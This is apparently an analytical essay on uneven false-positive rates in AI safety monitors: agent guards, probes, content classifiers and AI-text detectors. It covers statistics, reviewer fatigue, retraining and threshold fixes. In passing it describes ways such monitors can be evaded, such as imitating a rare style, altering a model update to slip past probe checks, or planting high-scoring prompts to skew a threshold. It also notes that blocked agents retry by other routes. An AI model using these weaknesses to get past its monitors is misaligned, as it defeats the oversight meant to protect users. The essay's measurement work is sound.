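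Style could matter here because the classifier judges permission from the user's messages. Anthropic says the classifier treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. Someone who usually phrases instructions as polite questions might have more actions blocked than someone who writes "fix this". This is a guess, since all 10,000 actions came from Anthropic employees' sessions and the company doesn't break down the results by writing style.

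### Repeated flags on one person

Even a 1 percent false positive rate matters for someone who sends many messages, because each message is another chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 100 harmless messages is about 10 percent in the common style, where the false positive rate is 0.1 percent, and 63 percent in the rare style, where it is 1 percent.

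The gap becomes far larger if the service punishes repeated flags. False positives may also cluster on certain people, for example those who keep using a phrase that sets off the monitor. The last column of the table assumes that a tenth of the people who write in the rare style have a false positive rate of 10 percent and the rest have a rate of zero, so the average is still 1 percent.

| False flags in 100 messages | Common style | Rare style, independent | Rare style, clustered |
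|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10% | 63% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 0.015% | 7.9% | 10% |
| At least 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 5.5% |

If errors are independent, a rule that suspends accounts after three flags would wrongly suspend people who write in the rare style at about 500 times the rate of people who write in the common one. When errors cluster, fewer people are ever falsely flagged, but each of them gets many flags. A moderator may see ten flags on one account as overwhelming evidence, even though all ten could be the same mistake repeated.

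These percentages are calculations, but tests have also found clustered errors. The agent guards' changed verdicts, for example, were concentrated on a few instructions. Real systems also have rules based on repeated flags. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's automatic mode stops the agent and asks the user to step in, or ends the process if no user is present.

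If false blocks were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4 percent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. But after a block, the agent often pursues the same goal in another way. If each new attempt had a 50 percent chance of another false block, a run of three would start at about one action in 1,000. Anthropic says the agent usually finds an alternative, so the real chance is probably lower. Clustering has less effect on the limit of 20 blocks, which would take an average of 5,000 harmless actions to reach at a false positive rate of 0.4 percent, and 500 at 4 percent.

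### What reviewers see

In the example, reviewers receive about 2,880 messages a day after both monitors have run, and 35 percent of them are in the rare style. At two minutes each, the rare-style messages take 34 hours to review, and 18 of them are harmful. Nearly half of the common-style messages that reach reviewers are harmful, compared with one in 57 of the rare-style messages.

Reviewers could respond by dismissing flags in the rare style almost automatically. If they recognised 90 percent of the flagged harmful messages in the common style but only 50 percent in the rare one, the pipeline would catch 81 percent of the harm in the common style and 45 percent in the rare one. The rare style would then have more false alarms and more missed harm. Reviewers who trust the monitor too much would make the opposite mistake and confirm its false positives.

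There is some direct evidence that people become less careful as they review more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one command on the screen with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automatic classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those after 50 or more prompts.

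Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less about the consequences. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic mode, but a catch rate of 13.6 percent is so low that correcting modest flaws in the study wouldn't make manual approval look reliable. The study makes the first half of the argument plausible, that long queues of mostly harmless cases dull attention. It didn't test professional moderators or compare writing styles, so it leaves open whether attention falls further for a style with more false alarms.

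### Retraining on flagged messages

Companies may retrain a monitor on messages it flagged earlier. This can narrow or widen the gap, depending mainly on who decides the labels. If careful reviewers correct the false alarms, the monitor gains the harmless examples it lacked in the rare style. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes such a loop, in which developers added seven false positives to the system's harmless examples, including prompts with terms such as "bomb calorimeter", a laboratory instrument.

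If the company instead treats flags as labels, false positives become training examples of harm, and retraining can teach the monitor to treat the rare style itself as a sign of harm. The table uses one day of traffic from the example and assumes that every message not labelled harmful becomes a harmless training example. Its last column gives the factor by which the rare style would appear to multiply the odds of harm.

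| Messages labelled harmful for retraining | Share in the rare style | Apparent effect on the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Only the truly harmful ones | 2% | × 1 |
| Everything the first monitor flagged | 16% | × 8 |
| Everything both monitors flagged | 35% | × 18 |
| Everything both flagged, after reviewers corrected 95% of false alarms | 7% | × 3.4 |

The rare style is unrelated to harm in this example, but a monitor retrained on the first monitor's flags would learn to multiply the odds of harm by eight for messages in that style. A harmless message that would otherwise score 0.05 would then score 0.30. If the second monitor checked the labels before retraining, the same message would score 0.49. The check raises the share of messages labelled harmful that really are harmful from 7 to 31 percent, but the remaining errors are concentrated in the rare style. Even if reviewers corrected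 95 percent of the false alarms, the retrained monitor would still noticeably treat the style as a sign of harm.

This is again a calculation. A real monitor would also have its original training data, which could weaken the effect, and it could learn to recognise harm well enough to rely less on style.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an early experiment in retraining a guard that judges a chatbot's answers, with the aim of reducing false positives. The experiment relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding similar unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 percentage points because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe. A company could create the same problem by adding to its training data thousands of harmless messages in a rare dialect but no harmful ones. The dialect's speakers would then face fewer false alarms but have less protection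 from abuse written in it.

Deciding which flags were mistakes also takes careful work. The same developers reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their guard and judged only 66.6 percent to be real model errors. Wrong benchmark labels played a part in 19.4 percent and policy disagreements in 18.1 percent, with some cases in more than one category. Retraining on all 3,107 without that review would have taught the guard many of the benchmarks' mistakes.

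## Measuring the difference between groups and reducing it

A company that changes its monitor to help one group of writers can end up protecting that group less. Before changing the monitor, it needs to know whether the difference it measured between groups is real, because comparing many groups on small tests produces large differences by chance.

### How large a gap chance can produce

Sabadin and colleagues simulated tests in which every group had a true error rate of 10 percent, then compared the best and worst results. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

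| Number of groups | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With ten groups of 100 cases each, the expected gap between the best and worst measured results is 9.2 points even when no group is truly worse off. Quadrupling the number of cases in each group only halves this gap. Adding groups widens it, because each new group is another chance of an unusually good or bad sample.

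The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a confidence interval, fails for the gap between the worst and best groups' error rates. It draws new samples from the collected cases and recalculates the gap each time. The gap can't be negative, so the interval lies above zero even if all groups are equal. Each redraw also adds noise to the noise already in the data, which tends to increase the gap. In the simulations, 95 percent bootstrap intervals never included a true gap of zero, and they included a true gap of 10 points only 64 to 76 percent of the time.

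Sabadin and colleagues recommend a permutation test instead. To compare false positives, a researcher shuffles the verdicts on all the harmless messages among the groups, keeping each group's number of messages the same. Any gap between the groups after a shuffle is due to chance, so thousands of shuffles show what gaps to expect if the monitor treats the groups equally. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. If several messages share a template or an author, the researcher has to keep their verdicts together when shuffling.

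This test showed that Qwen3Guard 8B's false positive rates didn't clearly differ between languages. The gap between its best and worst languages was 11.2 points, and shuffling produced an average gap of 11.6. The gap in missed hate speech was 68.6 points, far above the 23.5 expected by chance.

The problem comes from picking the best and worst groups after seeing the results. A company that names two groups in advance can use an ordinary confidence interval for the difference between them.

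### How many messages a test needs

If the usual error rate is 10 percent, testing about 200 messages per group gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a group whose rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 800 per group. Each group needs this many harmless messages and this many harmful ones, so a test of ten dialects needs at least 4,000 messages to detect 10-point differences in both kinds of error.

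Monitors with low false positive rates need much larger tests. For two groups chosen in advance, with false positive rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of harmless messages per group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 196 harmless messages per group for false-alarm rates of 10 and 20 percent, about 2,300 for 1 and 2 percent, and about 23,500 for 0.1 and 0.2 percent. In each case the second group's rate is twice the first's. Few test sets contain even 2,300 harmless messages in one dialect, so a finding of "no significant difference" at a strict threshold is often very weak evidence that the rates are equal.

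### Recall beside false positives

A monitor can lower its false positive rate for a group by getting better at recognising harm or by flagging less of everything. Only recall, the share of harmful text that the monitor flags, distinguishes the two. In the hate speech test, a low false positive rate in Hindi often meant only that the monitor couldn't read the text.

Measuring recall requires enough harmful messages, which are harder to collect than harmless ones. The phishing test described earlier had nine harmful emails in each language. A monitor with a true recall of 72 percent would catch all nine about one time in 20, so a monitor with a perfect score could still miss more than a quarter of attacks. Generating many messages from the same sentence pattern doesn't solve this, because they aren't independent. The implicit hate in the hate speech test came from only about 20 templates per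 language, which made the gap expected by chance about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent cases.

### Using a guard as the measuring instrument

Developers often use a guard model to check whether a change to a chatbot made its answers more harmful. If h is the share of harmful answers, R the guard's recall and F its false positive rate, the share it flags is

hR + (1 − h)F

If the guard's recall R and false positive rate F stay constant, a rise in the share of harmful answers, h, raises the flagged share by only R − F times as much. Suppose h rises by 10 points in two languages. The flagged share would rise by 8.5 points in a language where recall is 90 percent and the false positive rate is 5 percent, but by only 4 points where the rates are 60 and 20 percent, so the language in which the guard works worse would look safer.

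Nikkumbh and colleagues trained a small chatbot further on harmless instructions. The resulting rise in unsafe Korean answers was larger by the guard's labels than by native speakers' judgments. A guard with constant error rates can't overstate a rise, because R − F is at most 1. Either the guard's error rates changed along with the chatbot's way of answering, or the native speakers missed harmful answers that the guard flagged.

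Some evidence suggests that the error rates changed. One of the researchers read Korean answers from before and after the training without being told which version had written them. Among the answers the researcher considered safe, the guard flagged 3 of 148 from before the training and 9 of 135 from after it. However, the researcher knew what result to expect and could often guess the version from an answer's length.

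A company can check for this with little effort by running the same guard on answers to harmless requests. In Korean, flags on those answers rose by 5.5 points. If that rise was all false alarms, and false alarms added as much on harmful requests, the 12.7-point rise on harmful requests would shrink to 7.2 points, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 12.4. This correction is rough because nobody read the answers to the harmless requests.

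Switching to another guard wouldn't have helped, because Qwen3Guard agreed with the researchers' own labels on 24 of 30 Korean answers, while the three alternatives they tried agreed on 18, 20 and 22. The guard's errors also affect comparisons of remedies. Adding examples of refusals to the training data reduced the guard's Korean flags by 2.7 points more than a rival method did, but this may be because the guard is less likely to flag the wording of refusals. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend that native speakers read a sample of answers, without knowing which version produced them, before anyone relies on such a change.

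### Checks after a model update

A probe's false positive rate can change when the company updates the model whose activations the probe reads, even if the probe stays the same. Shire and Kim set probes to flag 1 percent of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with newer public versions. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and at least halved in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent while the AUC fell by less than 0.006, so a company that tracked only the AUC would have missed the increase.

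One study compared several checks that need no new labels, using 156 combinations of update, dataset and model layer. It counted an update as damaging if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half.

| Check after the update | Damaging cases caught | Other cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Large fall in AUC on old labelled prompts | 1.9% | 0% |
| False positive rate estimated from stored harmless prompts | 91.8% | 10.2% |
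| False positives counted on the same prompts | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| General test for any shift in scores | 96.6% | 45.7% |

The estimate applies the normal-curve formula given earlier to the mean and spread of the scores. The general test detects any change in the scores of harmless prompts, including changes far below the threshold, so it flags nearly half of the updates that did no damage. The 156 combinations come from only nine pairings of updates and datasets, so the exact percentages could differ considerably on other models.

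Shire and Kim didn't divide harmless prompts by language or style. A company worried about uneven errors would need a trusted set for each style, because an overall check can miss a change confined to a small part of the traffic. For example, in their attack experiment, they altered updates to lower the probe's scores for one category of harm at a time. For one of the three categories, the altered update passed both the AUC check and the estimated-rate check in three of five runs. They later added a check on labelled prompts from each category, which detected it.

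Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to within 2 percent of its target. The method depends heavily on the stored prompts being harmless. For a 1 percent target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest of the 1,000 scores, so ten harmful prompts with very high scores are enough to push it above nearly all other scores. When Shire and Kim planted ten such prompts, the probe flagged at most 1.7 percent of harmful requests.

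### Separate thresholds for each language or style

The most direct way to correct a score shift is to set each group's threshold using harmless text from that group. This can work very well if the monitor still ranks harmful text above harmless text.

Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, using detectors for watermarks, which are statistical patterns a model leaves in its text so that software can recognise the text. In one setup, a single threshold for eleven languages caught no watermarked text, although the average AUC was 0.986, while a separate threshold for each language caught 79.9 percent. With instruction-tuned models, the same type of watermark had an average AUC of 0.851, and separate thresholds raised detection only from 3.7 to 15.1 percent. The shared threshold caused misses here instead of false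 alarms, but the same reasoning applies to both.

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested false positives in an AI-text detector trained on Kazakh. He used human passages written before ChatGPT and compared the detector's default threshold with one meant to flag 1 percent of human text.

| Result | Default threshold | Threshold set on Kazakh text |
|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged | 7.6% | 0.8% |
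| 50-word human excerpts flagged | 24.4% | 1.0% |
| AI text caught, models seen in training | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| AI text caught, unseen models | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| 50-word AI excerpts caught | 99.5% | 67.5% |
| AI text caught, Kazakh model KazLLM | 85.9% | 47.1% |

For ordinary passages from familiar models, the new threshold removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and lost almost no detections. For short texts and KazLLM, it lost a third or more of the detections. Recalibrating five public detectors trained on English did not make them useful. When Ozaman reset their thresholds in the same way, none caught more than 1.3 percent of AI text. About a third of a checked sample of his human-written texts was truncated, badly formatted or possibly machine-translated.

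A group with a rare style may also have too little text to set a threshold accurately. Ozaman used 391 human passages and calculates that a threshold set to flag 1 percent of that many texts will usually have an actual false positive rate between 0.4 and 2.6 percent. Halving that range would take about four times as many texts. The texts also need to resemble what the monitor will receive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that detectors set to flag 1 percent of human text on benchmarks flagged more than that on older web pages.

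Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that separate thresholds have not been tested for agent guards, but a stricter blocking rule did not make those guards more consistent. When only the highest possible score counted as a block, translation changed even more of the verdicts of Nemotron 3.5 30B and several smaller guards.

### What a looser threshold costs

Raising the threshold for one group also lets through more harmful messages in that group's style, including abuse aimed at its members. In the earlier normal-curve example, suppose that harmless messages in a rare style score half a standard deviation too high and harmful ones score as usual. Raising the threshold from 2.33 to 2.83 for that style restores the 1 percent false positive rate, but recall falls from 75 to 57 percent.

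The company also has to guess which messages belong to the group. Suppose that 2 percent of messages are in the rare style, and a style classifier recognises 80 percent of them but also picks out 5 percent of all other messages. The looser threshold would then apply to 6.5 percent of the traffic, and about three-quarters of those messages would be in the common style. Languages are usually easier to identify than dialects, so setting thresholds by language leads to fewer of these errors. Anyone who wanted to avoid the monitor could also imitate the rare style.

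Grouping messages by writing style is probably better than grouping people by background. Kirichenko points out that any author can write formally or follow a rigid template, so part of a measured gap between groups may reflect the conditions in which they usually write. A separate threshold for second-language writers would not help a native speaker filling in the same template, and it would loosen the check on second-language writers who don't need the adjustment. It would also require the company to infer or record people's backgrounds.

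### Harmless and harmful examples in the same style

If a style appears equally often in harmful and harmless training examples, a monitor can't use it as evidence of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* used a language model to write harmful requests together with harmless ones that share their topic, tone and much of their vocabulary. When it disguised harmful requests as role-play or put them in code blocks, it did the same to harmless ones.

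The results are mixed evidence for the method. Adding harmless translations reduced the guard's tendency to flag text because of its script, but the finished guard still wrongly flagged most harmless prompts in Hindi and Thai. Matching examples evidently isn't enough when the guard handles the language poorly.

Ozaman tested the idea more directly using length. In his training data, AI text was usually shorter than human text, so detectors learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI. When he added text from two Kazakh-built models, one of which wrote particularly short passages, the detector's false positive rate on 50-word human excerpts rose from 24.4 to 82.2 percent at the default threshold. In a related version of the detector, he shortened many of the human training passages to match the AI ones, which cut the rate from 26.9 to 13.2 percent. With thresholds set on human text, this matching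 lowered recall on short AI excerpts only slightly, from 95.7 to 94.2 percent. Separate thresholds for short texts reduced false positives further but lowered recall much more.

The same approach could work for dialect, though length is much easier to adjust. The extra examples also have to stay in proportion to the rest of the data. In an early version of HaloGuard's training data, harmless translations made up 65.6 percent of the pool, and the guard caught less harmful content in English. The developers then limited how many examples each language could contribute. Translation models also typically refused to translate 5 to 20 percent of the harmful examples, and more in low-resource languages, which again skews the data toward harmless examples.

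### New labels from people who know the variety

Relabelling addresses cases in which annotators mistook a dialect for abuse. Sap and colleagues showed that telling annotators about a tweet's dialect changes their labels, but they didn't train a classifier on the new labels in that experiment. A proper test would train two monitors on the same messages, one with the old labels and one with labels from speakers of the dialect, and judge both against labels from other speakers of the dialect. No one seems to have run such a test yet, so we don't know how many false positives relabelling would remove.

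Speakers of a dialect should recheck messages labelled harmless as well as those labelled harmful. Sabadin and colleagues argue that annotators who read too much harm into a dialect also overlook abuse aimed at its speakers. Rechecking only the messages labelled harmful would reduce false alarms but leave that abuse labelled harmless.

Relabelling is expensive because each message needs labels from several speakers. In the study by Nikkumbh and colleagues, two Korean speakers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.59 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A company would also need a rule for settling disagreements.

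### Translation before classification

A company could translate every message into standard English and run the monitor on the result. Translation models tend to clean up slang and hurried notes. This makes translated test sets misleading, but it might help here because the monitor would receive text closer to its training data.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger name this as another untested remedy for agent guards. The closest successful test changed the script but kept the language. Kazakhstan is moving from Cyrillic to a Latin alphabet. Ozaman's detector, with its threshold set on Cyrillic text, caught none of the AI text in Latin letters. Converting the letters back to Cyrillic before scoring raised the detection rate to 99.0 percent. The detector flagged only 0.4 percent of converted human text, so the gain didn't come from flagging everything.

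Translation is much riskier than converting letters. Ozaman created the Latin text with a program, and reversing its rules restored 96.1 percent of words exactly. No comparable rules exist for turning Amharic into English or a dialect into a standard variety. A translation can remove an insult or soften a threat, and the monitor would then miss it. Refusals like those HaloGuard's developers encountered would also be a problem in daily use, because the monitor would have no translation to score. Treating a refusal as a flag would add the translator's own false positives.

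### A stronger second monitor

The number of false alarms a second monitor removes depends on whether it shares the first one's weakness, but results from testing each monitor separately can sometimes set useful limits on that number.

In the agent guard test, Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 37.9 percent of safe steps when the request was in Turkish, and Claude Sonnet 5 blocked 7.7 percent. If a step were blocked only when both guards agreed, the system would block at most 7.7 percent of safe steps. It would still catch at least 96 percent of unsafe steps, since each guard missed about 2 percent. The drawback is that Claude would have to check every step Nemotron blocked, which was about 55 percent of all the steps in this test. The figures for the combined system are calculated from separate runs, and nobody tested the two guards as a cascade.

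A larger version of the same guard may help much less. HaloGuard's developers suggest using their 4B model to recheck borderline cases from the 0.8B one. But the two models wrongly flagged 60.7 and 68.5 percent of the same set of harmless Hindi prompts, so at least 29 percent of the prompts must have been flagged by both. Those false alarms would remain even if both models had to agree before a prompt was flagged.

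Some systems instead flag a text if either of two monitors flags it. Ozaman paired his detector with Binoculars, which often caught AI text that his detector missed. He reset both thresholds to keep the combined false positive rate near 1 percent. Detection of KazLLM's text rose from 45.9 to 57.6 percent, but detection of text from familiar models fell from 98.7 to 85.2 percent. He chose this combination after seeing test results, and he calls the gain unproven.

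### Abstaining on unfamiliar text

A monitor can also return no result for text it wasn't built to assess. Turnitin's AI detector does this based on language as well as length. According to Ozaman, the detector supports seven languages and returns no report for text in any other. This prevents false accusations against students who write in an unsupported language such as Kazakh, but also leaves AI text in that language undetected.

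A monitor for harmful content can't stop there, because someone has to decide what happens to the message. In the previous section's example of a service with 10 million messages a day, 200,000 are in the rare style. If reviewers spent two minutes on each of these, they would need about 6,700 hours a day and would prevent roughly 2,000 false alarms. Letting them all through would also prevent those false alarms, but it would let through the 18 harmful messages that the monitor now catches each day.

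Sabadin and colleagues recommend a narrower form of abstention, in which people who speak the language review only the uncertain cases. This would cost far less, but it misses the monitor's high-confidence errors, such as the early HaloGuard's near-certain flag on a Chinese sentence about the weather. Abstaining whenever text looks unusual would not have helped in the film review experiment described earlier, because the classifier judged the unfamiliar business reviews just as accurately.

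Tests of how often monitors abstain on different dialects or styles seem to be lacking. A fair test would count, for each group, the messages the monitor declined to judge. Without that count, a monitor that ignored every message in Amharic could appear fair because its false positive rate in that language would be zero, even though it gave Amharic speakers no protection.
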